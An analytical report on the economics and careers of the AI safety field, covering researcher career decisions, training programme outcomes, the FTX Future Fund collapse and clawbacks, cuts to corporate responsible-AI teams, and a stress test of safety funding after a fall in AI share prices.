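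He also considered whether someone worried about AI should work at such a company. He put the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. But he judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can do things outsiders can't, such as sharing credible evidence of danger or setting an example in testing. He added that he might have joined even if he had judged otherwise, since a person can do good inside a harmful organisation. This argument is hard to test from outside, and would be convenient for someone who wanted the job for other reasons.

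Other objections concerned the field as a whole, because Anthropic already employs a large share of safety researchers. This could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company and leave the field overexposed to one organisation's mistakes. Carlsmith accepted that he was making this problem worse and said he was mostly "biting the bullet". He argued that his particular job was much more useful at Anthropic than it would be elsewhere. Even if everyone who joins is right to make the same argument, the field can end up more concentrated than any of them would choose.

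He negotiated some independence in advance. Anthropic would have to approve what he published about his work there, but he could write freely about everything else, provided he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He agreed to keep the communications staff informed of his plans. He also expected informal pressures, and said that if those pressures stopped him from writing as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

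One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why someone who would help evaluate Claude should stand to lose a fortune in shares if he concluded that it was unsafe. An Anthropic employee answered that they hardly thought about the value of their shares, and that friends, status and a secure job were stronger sources of bias. Another reader pointed out that people often fail to notice what influences them. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to trust the claim about the shares.

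Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for the time being. He wanted to give money away, but he also mentioned security, freedom to choose his next job, and perhaps raising children. He also raised the harder question of what companies should do in general. They could pay safety staff as much as their colleagues but entirely in cash, which would remove the conflict of interest at some cost to the company. Expecting safety staff to refuse shares would mean a large pay cut for them, and might drive away strong researchers who care about both safety and money.

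Anthropic also gives people with charitable aims a reason to keep their shares. According to the same employee, the company adds three shares for every one that fairly early staff give to charity, on up to half their holding, while later arrivals get a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of theirs. An early employee with $1 million in shares could therefore direct $2 million to charity by giving up $500,000. The match could reasonably attract idealistic researchers, but it also gives critics another reason to expect safety charities to depend on Anthropic's value.

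Carlsmith's account is good evidence of which considerations matter to a thoughtful person, but not of how most people weigh them. He has rare bargaining power, and few 24-year-olds could negotiate the right to criticise an employer in print. People who regretted joining an AI company, or were rejected by one, also have less reason to publish an essay about it.

### Where trainees end up

Figures on where trainees go come mainly from the programmes that train them. MATS had trained 446 people by the time it advertised its summer 2026 round. The advertisement says that about 80% of alumni now work directly on AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, introduces the programme as the largest source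 of new safety researchers in the world. MATS sponsors the podcast.

MATS published results by cohort for 106 respondents to a more detailed survey from 2025. Adding up the cohorts puts about 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and about 81% at leading AI companies. Many people must appear in both categories, perhaps because a job at Anthropic counts as both, so the survey can't show how many alumni chose a company over a non-profit. MATS also warns that people who are doing well are more likely to respond.

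Of the 20 respondents from the earliest cohorts, 18 had received funding after the programme, compared with about 16 of the 63 from the latest four cohorts. Recent alumni have had less time to win grants, but the difference could also mean that early graduates had to live on grants while later ones found jobs readily.

Thirty-two respondents said they had gained research skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from a mentor. They named contacts and credentials more than twice as often as skill. This makes sense in a field where employers receive far more applications than they can assess, but it means that part of the programme's effect is on who gets the jobs. Someone who would have become a safety researcher anyway counts as a success in the 80% figure.

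Critics of these programmes worry instead that trainees will take their new skills to teams that make AI more powerful. In an informal 2025 count of about 650 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, about 30 (4.5%) had jobs at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The count relied on AI tools and one person's judgement about what safety work is, so it shows only that the share was probably small. It does not include later moves, or measure how much safety-team work helps a company build and sell stronger models.

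### Careers with a deadline

Forecasts that AI will soon surpass people reduce the value of long training. If people's research will remain useful for *T* more years, someone who starts safety work now has *T* years to contribute, while someone who first spends five years on a doctorate has *T* − 5. The doctorate is then worthwhile only if it makes the person at least *T*/(*T* − 5) times as productive. That threshold is 1.2 times for someone who expects 30 useful years, but 3.5 times for someone who expects seven, which hardly any degree could achieve.

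Most people are unsure how many working years they have left. If seven and 30 years are equally likely, starting now gives an average of 18.5 years of work and starting after a five-year doctorate gives 13.5, so the doctorate has to make someone only about 1.4 times as productive to break even. Someone this unsure should plan almost as if they expected 30 years, because that possibility accounts for most of the working years. Doctoral students also do research while they study, which makes the degree look better.

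The main argument against this conclusion is that some years matter more than others. Work in the last few years before very powerful AI might matter far more than work at other times, and if such AI is 30 years away, many other people will have joined the field by then. Someone who believes both has good reason to focus on short timelines even if longer ones are more likely. Students have another reason to hurry, because AI agents can already improve small models' behaviour and may do much of the work students trained for by the time they qualify.

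Some students have acted on such reasoning. *Forbes* reported in August 2025 that one student left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for fear of advanced AI and took a writing job at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and that another left Harvard to work at Redwood Research. These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have counted how many students have done the same. Students also leave university during a boom for start-ups and high salaries, so anyone counting them would have to ask why they left. A few years later, some would probably remember their reasons differently, as the xenotransplantation researchers did.

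There is also little evidence that forecasts of rapid AI progress make researchers prefer short projects. Company interpretability teams have turned towards quicker results, and MATS asks fellows to complete a first project in 12 weeks, but release dates and budgets could explain both. Biologists had good reason to choose manageable topics after the NIH doubled its budget, even without expecting any upheaval. Short grants, release schedules and forecasts of rapid progress all encourage short projects, so we can't tell from a project's length which of them caused it.

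Forecasts about AI sometimes come from the organisations that fund careers in AI safety. Carlsmith recalled a summary of the ideas his team at Open Philanthropy set out to investigate: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team published long reports on these ideas so that sceptics could check the reasoning, which is far better than making unsupported promises. But one funder was still an important source of both the expectations and the grants. If the predicted timelines prove too short, students who gave up degrees will lose more than the forecasters.

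### The cost of changing fields

Researchers who change subject tend to produce less influential work. *The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, measured this across about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and 1.7 million American patents.

For papers, they compared the journals a scientist cites in a new paper with those the scientist cited over the previous three years. The size of the pivot is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how closely their proportions match. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the lists share no journals. A scientist who used to divide their references equally between two journals and now cites only one of them has a pivot of about 0.29.

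Hill and colleagues then measured how often papers became hits, meaning they were among the 5% most cited in their field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% became hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over five decades. Patents showed a similar pattern.

People may change subject because their old work was going badly, which would make pivots look more harmful than they are. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that pushed scientists to move. Papers about COVID-19 attracted many citations, but they did worse the further their authors had moved to write them. The penalty also appeared among scientists who had to change direction after other researchers retracted work they relied on.

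In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised its data and breadth but wanted more on the benefits of changing subject. The reviewer also suggested other possible explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer to publish, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure how far researchers moved.

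On these average hit rates, the largest pivot cuts a scientist's chance of a hit to less than a third, so a hit in safety would have to be worth about 3.4 times as much as one in the old subject to justify the move. Many people in the field believe it is worth far more. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research prevents harm, and the drop in hit rate may be partly temporary, since scientists who stay in the new field build up knowledge there.

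The penalty for changing fields is probably much lower for most people who join AI safety from machine learning. Someone who moves from making image models more accurate to studying how they work will still cite many of the same conferences, so a measure based on citations would record only a small pivot, and another small one if they moved back. A physicist or lawyer who joins the field makes a much larger change, and after several years in safety faces another large change to leave it.

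How easily safety researchers can leave the field depends on their topic. An interpretability researcher who has spent five years writing code for large models could move into commercial work if companies were hiring. Someone who spent those years on agent foundations, or on the details of one proposed AI treaty, has skills that few employers outside the field want. Their work may be just as valuable, or more valuable by the expected-value standard, but they are taking a greater personal risk. After FTX collapsed in 2022, people who had staked their careers on its money quickly had to find out where else they could use their skills.

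## What happened when safety money was withdrawn

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, planned to give away everything he earned. In February 2022 his foundation opened the Future Fund to pay for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including the safe development of AI. The fund's four-person team planned to give out at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle manage $1 billion (*Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). The whole team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation letter, they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to (quoted in Fortune, 2022).

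At about the same time, large technology companies laid off tens of thousands of people, including staff on responsible-AI teams, which study problems such as bias in the companies' products. Both events resemble natural experiments, in which something outside researchers' control takes money from some groups and not from others. However, FTX was a single donor, and it failed during an AI boom for reasons unrelated to AI. The technology companies cut their responsible-AI staff shortly before they began the largest AI spending in history.

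### What FTX gave to AI safety

The fund had awarded $160 million across all causes by 1 September 2022, including $10 million for a start-up working on a vaccine, according to Fortune (2022). People often mistake this total for a pledge made at launch and compare it with the $18.7 million that reached AI safety, as if the fund had kept about an eighth of its promise.

| Amount | What it covers |
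|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | Planned giving in 2022, all causes |
| $132 million | 262 grants and investments by June 2022, all causes |
| $160 million | Awards by 1 September 2022, all causes |
| $20 million | The 76 grants by June that the fund classed as AI |
| $18.7 million | AI safety grants that one researcher could identify by name, February to August |
| About $32 million | AI safety grants over the same months, estimated from the fund's database |

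AI safety received roughly 15 to 20% of the fund's awards. Much of the rest went to pandemic prevention and to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money.

The $32 million estimate is probably closer to the truth than $18.7 million, because five recipients account for nearly $21 million. They are Redwood Research ($6.6 million), the Center for AI Safety (at least $6.5 million), Ought, which was building the AI research assistant Elicit ($5 million), a mathematician at Cornell University ($1.5 million) and the Alignment Research Center, or ARC ($1.25 million). None of these totals shows how much money had reached grantees when the exchange failed.

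Sixty of the 76 AI grants came through "regrantors", more than 100 people to whom the fund gave budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Many of the recipients were independent researchers whom a large foundation would have struggled to find or assess. When the fund closed, the field lost many of its separate decision-makers as well as the money, and it depended more heavily on Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). For a funder who wanted diversity, that would have been a loss even if other donors had replaced all the money.

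### Giving the money back

A bankrupt company's estate, the legal body that collects its assets for creditors, can demand the return of some earlier payments. American law makes payments from the last 90 days before bankruptcy the easiest to recover. Courts can also reverse earlier payments, generally going back up to two years, if the company made them fraudulently or received too little in return. A charity usually gives its donor nothing of financial value, and the Future Fund was less than nine months old, so the estate could in principle pursue every grant.

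Anthropic received far more from FTX than any charity did and kept it, while charities that had received a hundredth as much had to hire lawyers. According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, *The New York Times* counted more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, of which $500 million went to Anthropic. Anthropic could keep the money because FTX had received shares in exchange, which its estate sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

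How badly a charity suffered depended a good deal on how much of its grant it had already spent. ARC's staff decided that their $1.25 million morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and in 2024 they returned it, less legal and administrative costs. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) described the choice as "a particularly straightforward decision" because ARC had not spent most of the money and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. The staff thought the choice would be harder for organisations that had spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started.

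Lightcone, Oliver Habryka's organisation, had spent or committed its FTX money by the time the fraud came to light, and by early 2023 it had run out of cash. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy to help repay the creditors, but it declined. The FTX estate then sued. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal, Habryka reports that Lightcone returned around half of what it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15% on lawyers, which would leave it about 35%.

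Jaan Tallinn and the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, partly as an advance. Tallinn will hold back half of what he would otherwise give Lightcone on the fund's recommendation until the amount withheld reaches $1.29 million. Lightcone therefore needs $2.58 million in recommendations before he pays any further ones in full.

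Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed 80,000 Hours and several other projects, returned everything it had received from FTX in 2022, which *EV updates* puts at $26,786,503. Donors had agreed to this use of any money that did not come from FTX itself. Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations over the following year or two, because the crisis had made the drawbacks of centralisation much more obvious.

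In October 2023 the FTX estate was still investigating past donations. It asked a court for permission to demand documents from the Center for AI Safety about at least $6.5 million in donations, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The centre had kept working in the meantime, and in May 2023 it organised the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

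Most individual researchers were at less risk of having to return FTX money than they thought. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, an independent researcher describes waiting for the estate to ask for the money back, although the grant was old enough to fall outside the 90-day period. A commenter on *habryka's Quick takes* found a passage in the Effective Ventures court papers suggesting that suing many of the smaller recipients would have cost more than it recovered. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, so American grantees were probably safe after that if the estate had not sued them and they had not agreed to extend the deadline. One recipient celebrated by giving the whole grant to charities that help the world's poorest people.

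The clawbacks resulted from a fraud, and most of them would not happen if a solvent donor became poorer. Still, an organisation may have to repay money it has already spent on salaries and leases, so expanding as fast as a donor wants carries a risk that slower growth avoids.

### Who shrank and who stepped in

Lightcone cut its spending from about $8 million a year to about $3 million. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave it $1 million in 2023, and the writer Scott Alexander gave $100,000. After FTX encouraged it to expand aggressively, Lightcone had bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into a conference centre. The centre earned $1.8 million in 2024, more than the $1 million forecast. It still lost about $800,000 after interest and running costs, but Habryka expected it to break even in 2025.

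Lightcone had not fully recovered when it lost its Open Philanthropy money in Good Ventures' 2024 cuts. Habryka estimated that only about a sixth of its 2022 funding remained. Lightcone's decline therefore had causes other than FTX, and not all of them were financial. In 2023 it closed a shared office for safety researchers in Berkeley, and Habryka explained that he had lost much of his trust in the community the office served, partly because of FTX.

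Universities lost money too. A Reuters investigation, summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), found that some researchers never received grants they had been promised, and others were trying to return theirs.

The larger AI safety organisations mostly survived. Redwood continued with support from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $5.3 million in 2023. Ought moved its research assistant, Elicit, into a company of the same name, which raised $9 million from investors that year. The 2026 table of events in the field lists no closure of a safety research group in 2022 or 2023 apart from the Future Fund. But its compiler searched for well-known organisations, so the table would not include a researcher who lost a $40,000 grant and went back to an ordinary software job.

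New money soon exceeded what FTX had provided. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023. That April the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and by the end of the year AI companies had promised about $20 million for outside research. ChatGPT had appeared less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and the excitement that followed helped replace the lost funding. FTX's collapse is therefore poor evidence of what a general fall in AI investment would do.

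Governments and companies did not necessarily fund the same people as the earlier funders. An institute that tests commercial models has little need for self-taught theorists, and none of the new sources offered grants comparable to the regrantors' quick, small and unconventional ones. The rise in safety preprints does not show whether independent researchers shared in the growth.

### How the funding bar moved

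Much of the money the field lost was money it had expected but never received. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) puts the loss at several hundred million dollars a year relative to expectations a year earlier, which is several times what AI safety ever received from the fund. But people had already left jobs, founded organisations and signed leases because they expected the money, and the consequences remained after it was gone.

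Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for reducing long-term risks within days of FTX's collapse, while it worked out how much to raise its bar, the standard a project has to meet to win funding. The collapse was only one reason. Moskovitz's fortune depended heavily on Meta shares, which lost nearly two thirds of their value in 2022. Because two of the field's largest donors became poorer in the same year, nobody can isolate FTX's effect on the bar. Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023, which helps explain why the funding shortage did not last.

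When a donor leaves, the bar for funding can end up higher than it was before the donor arrived. Suppose funders have $20 million a year and 100 groups each ask for $400,000. Funders can support the best 50. A new donor then doubles the money and attracts another 100 applicants of similar quality, so funders can still support half. If the donor leaves and the applicants stay, funders can support only 50 of 200. A group now has to be in the best quarter to get funded, although the total budget is the same as at the start.

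FTX's collapse seems to have left a surplus of workers. Nobody has counted the people who changed careers because of FTX, but informal guesses run into the hundreds. The cobweb model predicts a similar surplus after any sudden rise in jobs, but when a donor lasts only nine months, the jobs disappear before newcomers can finish their training.

The effect was most visible in small grants. By September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives many independent AI researchers their first grant, was about $450,000 a month short of what it wanted to spend. A related fund for community projects was $550,000 short. The Long-Term Future Fund's typical AI safety grant was around $25,000, so its gap equaled about 18 such grants a month, though the fund also supports work on other risks. Changes in its relationship with Open Philanthropy caused part of the gap.

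In 2022, some people in effective altruism already feared that easy money was attracting applicants who did not care about the work. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes an essay from that April about online groups that swapped tips on winning grants, and about a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions. If those fears were right, some of the projects that lost funding when the bar rose should never have had it. The fund planned to compare the quality of its different kinds of grants but closed before finishing.

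### The cuts to responsible-AI teams

Technology companies laid off far more people. Layoffs.fyi, which tracks job losses in the industry, counted about 165,000 in 2022 and more than 260,000 in 2023. The responsible-AI teams affected were small, and the three best-known cases differ a good deal.

| Company | Cuts across the company | What happened to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | About half of roughly 7,500 staff | Lost all but one member |
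| Microsoft, March 2023 | 10,000 jobs, just under 5% | Lost its last seven or so members |
| Meta, November 2023 | About 21,000 jobs in the preceding year, roughly a quarter | Broken up, with most members moved to other AI teams |

Elon Musk dismissed half of Twitter's staff a week after buying the company. Its ethical-AI team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, had shown that the site's image-cropping software favoured some faces over others, and that its algorithm gave right-leaning politicians more reach than left-leaning ones in most of the countries the team studied. The published findings remain available, but the audits stopped. Chowdhury co-founded a non-profit, Humane Intelligence, and in August 2023 helped to run a public contest in Las Vegas where more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots misbehave.

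Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, according to the newsletter Platformer. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere, and the layoffs removed the rest. Platformer reported that an executive had told the team of pressure from the company's leaders to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Among the team's later work was a memo warning that an image generator could threaten artists' livelihoods by letting anybody copy their style.

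Microsoft's ethics and society team fared much worse than the company as a whole, since a 5% cut would have removed only one or two people from a team of 30. But Microsoft said in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, many of them part-time. Seven jobs are 2% of that number, a smaller share than the company cut overall. The case is better evidence that Microsoft stopped paying for a separate group of critics inside its product teams than that it stopped paying for responsible AI.

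A lack of money is a poor explanation for the Microsoft cut. In January 2023 the company announced 10,000 job losses and, five days later, a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. It was moving money into AI while shrinking elsewhere. Musk, by contrast, had bought Twitter with a lot of debt and was cutting nearly everything.

Meta's team, formed in 2019, had worked on problems such as fairness in the company's algorithms. The Information reported that most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible AI. About three weeks later it released Purple Llama, a free set of tools for filtering dangerous requests to chatbots and testing whether models write insecure code. Meta evidently still wanted safety work that was useful for its own models and their users. It is less clear what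 happened to the team's research on older systems, such as those that choose advertisements.

These teams worked mainly on fairness, transparency and harm to users, so what happened to them is only indirect evidence about alignment research. The number of technical staff working on alignment was growing in the same period. However, both these teams and alignment researchers inside companies may have to tell colleagues that a product is not ready.

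Companies have also dissolved teams whose work was closer to alignment when money was plentiful. OpenAI ended its Superalignment team in May 2024. That October, just after raising $6.6 billion from investors, it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. A team's survival therefore depends less on how much money its company has than on whether the company's leaders still want the team's work.

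### What helped organisations to survive

Reserves helped organisations that were free to use them. ARC had not spent its grant, so it could return the money without going into debt, but it could not use that money to pay its researchers. Its other supporters kept the work going. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica had a grant from another Bankman-Fried family foundation that was due to continue until 2024. When the payments stopped, its leaders told staff that they would use other resources to continue the project. An organisation that relied on monthly payments from a single donor and had no reserves could not have done that.

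Having several funders protects an organisation less than one might expect. In 2022 Lightcone had three large funders. FTX failed, and Good Ventures later stopped funding it for reasons that, in Habryka's account, had little to do with the quality of its work. The third, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asks advisers to step aside when they have a close connection to an applicant, and about half of them could not recommend money for Lightcone because they knew its staff. Rules like this can exclude many supporters of a group at the centre of a small community. Lightcone's individual donors were useful partly because they did not answer to a committee.

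Income from customers also helped. Lightcone could rent out its conference centre, and Ought had a product that investors wanted, but both had to spend staff time on work that customers would pay for. Inside companies, being useful to a product helped in the same way. Meta kept people who could make its chatbots safer to release, and Microsoft kept far more people on responsible AI than it dismissed. Neither company had the same reason to keep a team that mainly raised objections.

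These patterns come from organisations that survived and wrote about it, or that were famous enough for journalists to follow. The 60 AI grants that the Future Fund made through regrantors are a fairer sample because they were chosen before the collapse, and archived copies of the fund's website still list many of the recipients. A researcher could find out how much of each grant the recipient received, what other money they had in November 2022, and whether they were still working on AI safety two years later. That would probably take a few weeks.

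## What a sharp fall in AI investment would do to safety work

AI safety groups recovered fairly quickly from the collapse of FTX, largely because the AI boom brought in new money. They could not expect the same help in a contraction, meaning a large and lasting fall in AI investment and in the market value of AI companies. The harm to a funder or organisation would depend on its exposure, which is the share of its money that would shrink if AI companies lost value. Safety researchers would feel a contraction through their employers, donors, governments and the job market, which would not all be affected equally or at the same time.

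### Money held in AI shares

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock market listing, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, and by 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In October, Sataua (2026) valued the pledge at about $79 billion in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, using the price from the last private funding round. Pollard (2026) put it at $112 billion in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, using the listing price. The pledged shares were the same, but their value rose by 40% because investors were willing to pay more for them. By the same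 calculation, the pledge was worth about $151 billion at the opening trade and about $118 billion two trading days later.

Anthropic told investors that the pledges are voluntary and revocable. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when, and they can put it into private foundations or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that gives donors an immediate tax benefit, lets them recommend grants later, and has no minimum annual payout.

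Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which may support non-profits or pay groups of people directly. The board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If it did so after the first such rise, the fund would be worth about twice as much as before, so the fund's value can rise faster than the share price.

Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares to charity three for one, and about half of its staff take part. A charity therefore receives four shares for each one an employee gives, and the share price would have to fall by more than three quarters before those four were worth less than the employee's one share originally was. The other shareholders bear the cost, since each new share slightly reduces the value of theirs. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic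 had shown prospective investors the resulting non-cash expense. Shareholders may be less willing to accept that expense when they are losing money, though Anthropic would find it awkward to withdraw a match its staff had relied on.

| Source of money | Value | When holders can sell or give |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the listing price | Some shares after about 180 days, the rest within 365 |
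| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion at the listing price | Anthropic has announced no timetable for grants |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares | About $20 billion at the listing price | For most, within 180 days |
| Anthropic's match | About $46 billion at the listing price | Follows the employees' gifts |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | About $130 billion in October 2025 | OpenAI's shares have no public market yet |
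| Moskovitz and Tuna's former Anthropic stake | Billions | Unknown |

The employee figures are scaled down from a *TechCrunch* estimate based on a share price of $95. The OpenAI Foundation received roughly 26% of OpenAI when the company reorganised in October 2025, and the stake's value has probably changed a good deal since.

Little of the Anthropic money can reach charities before spring 2027. Most staff and early investors have to wait up to 180 days after the listing, until mid-May, to sell their shares, although they may be able to sell sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell everything. If the price collapsed during the winter, most of these shareholders could not limit their losses, because lock-up agreements usually forbid hedging as well as selling.

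It is harder to say how exposed the field's biggest existing donors are. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit, which may or may not be Good Ventures, and outsiders cannot tell whether the shares will ever pay for safety research.

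Most of their fortune comes from Meta, which is also spending heavily on AI, so a contraction would probably hit its shares too. The fall in Meta's shares in 2022 showed that a donor can be badly exposed to technology shares without owning any AI start-up. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, is probably exposed as well.

### A stress test

Nobody knows how much of the money Anthropic's founders have pledged will go to AI safety, so these figures are illustrative. If the founders paid out 5% of their pledge each year and gave a tenth of that to AI safety, safety groups would receive $560 million a year at the listing price. After an 80% fall in the share price, they would receive $112 million, less than the $140 million or more that Coefficient Giving alone granted for technical safety research in 2025.

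| Assumption changed | Safety money a year at the listing price | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | $560 million | $112 million |
| Founders pay out 10% a year | $1.12 billion | $224 million |
| Only a fiftieth goes to safety | $112 million | $22 million |
| Founders sell half the shares before the fall | $560 million | $336 million |
| Founders withdraw half the pledge after the fall | $560 million | $56 million |

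According to TNW, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. A 10% payout, the rate in Ransohoff's model, would produce about $37 billion a year for all causes. An 80% fall in the value of those assets would reduce that to about $7 billion.

The founders' choice of causes matters as much as the share price. If they gave 2% of their donations to safety instead of 10%, the field would receive $112 million a year even without a crash. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that his organisation had "basically no idea" how large it would become, because Anthropic's donors were separate individuals.

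This money would come on top of what safety groups already receive. If the price fell before the founders paid anything, groups would lose income they had expected, as many of FTX's grantees did, but could in principle carry on as they were. Existing funders also have some room to cut their giving. According to estimates Manifund collected, the listed funders gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Their giving would have to fall almost 70% from the 2026 figure to return to the 2025 level, and many people in the field thought 2025 was a good year.

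Safety organisations will have grown by the time investment falls. A group that doubled its staff in 2026 cannot go back to its 2025 budget without dismissing half of them, and some of those dismissed may leave the field for good. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, expected safety funding to pass $1 billion a year soon and perhaps reach several billion. The longer groups plan around such figures, the more damage a fall to the old level would do.

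A contraction would also make researchers cheaper to employ. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, $560 million pays for 1,120 people and $112 million pays for 224, a loss of 80%. If salaries and computing costs halved in the contraction, $112 million would pay for 448 people, a loss of 60%. People hired at the old salaries would still face a pay cut or dismissal.

### Company safety teams

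Anthropic has enough cash to keep its safety staff through a long contraction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing required before the company's listing, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. The listing added to this, but by less than the full $81.3 billion, because existing holders were selling some of the shares and would keep the proceeds (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The company may also have raised $26 billion from a private share sale at the same time, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*. Anthropic therefore had at most about $238 billion.

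Four hundred safety researchers at $1 million each would cost $400 million a year, or less than 0.2% of that sum, so their salaries would not determine whether the company survived.

Computing costs would matter far more. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. If, for illustration, it had to pay this evenly over ten years and its revenue fell 80% from the pace of the third quarter of 2026, it would owe $80 billion a year and take in about $13 billion. Its cash would last about three and a half years, or less after paying staff and other bills. Managers would look for savings everywhere, and they might well ask what each safety project contributes to revenue.

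Safety researchers who kept their jobs might still have more chips than before. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled for computing power because customers were using the chips. If customers disappeared while the company still had to pay for its data centres, some machines would stand idle, and researchers could run experiments on them at little extra cost. The company might prefer to rent the machines out, but few renters would pay a good price in a contraction.

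Anthropic's founders could protect safety work from impatient shareholders if they wanted to. They will together control 50.1% of the votes on most questions, and Sataua notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how that block votes. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to weigh its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly against its shareholders' returns.

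Anthropic's founders may not want to protect safety work if investment falls sharply. Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that its main plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this would probably protect its work on more capable models first. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic understated to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, the filing is weak evidence of what the founders would do, but they have given investors little warning that they would put safety before survival.

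The 2022 and 2023 layoffs suggest that usefulness to a product would protect a team more than the word "safety" in its name. Staff who test models before release or stop agents from damaging customers' data would be hard to lay off, since customers who had become careful with money would not want an unreliable product. Researchers studying dangers that may appear in ten years would have a weaker case for keeping their jobs, as would anyone whose main job is to tell colleagues to stop what they are doing.

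Pay would fall even for people who kept their jobs. A researcher's yearly share grant, worth $400,000 at the listing price, would be worth $80,000 after an 80% fall. Many researchers would normally leave for a rival, but its shares would probably have fallen too. Universities and government institutes, which cannot match company pay today, would become more attractive.

### Governments and the job market

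Government laboratories would be the least exposed part of the field at first, because ministers set their budgets in advance and do not pay for them with AI shares. When fuel cells fell out of fashion, public programmes likewise continued while private investors withdrew. A contraction could even solve the laboratories' biggest staffing problem, which is keeping people. Berger told Smith that the government institutes had found this hard.

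The protection that public funding gives safety work would weaken over time. If AI investment has been holding up the wider economy, a contraction would reduce tax revenue, and a treasury looking for savings would examine the budget of a small institute that tests AI systems in which interest has faded. Some public programmes, such as Britain's Alignment Project, also depend partly on company gifts, which a company in financial trouble could stop giving.

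Governments may also lose interest. Many safety researchers justify their work with forecasts of rapid progress, and investors buy AI shares because of similar forecasts. If the shares collapsed, a finance minister might conclude that the forecasts were wrong, and that the warnings based on them were wrong too. The warnings could still be right, since a system can be dangerous without being profitable. But in the late 1980s sponsors cut good AI research along with bad, and researchers avoided the cuts by renaming their work.

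Companies would lay off machine-learning engineers, some of whom would apply for safety jobs, while students who had started training during the boom would keep graduating. Non-profits could choose among much stronger applicants than they see now. A newcomer who had just finished a 12-week fellowship would compete with people who had spent five years training commercial models.

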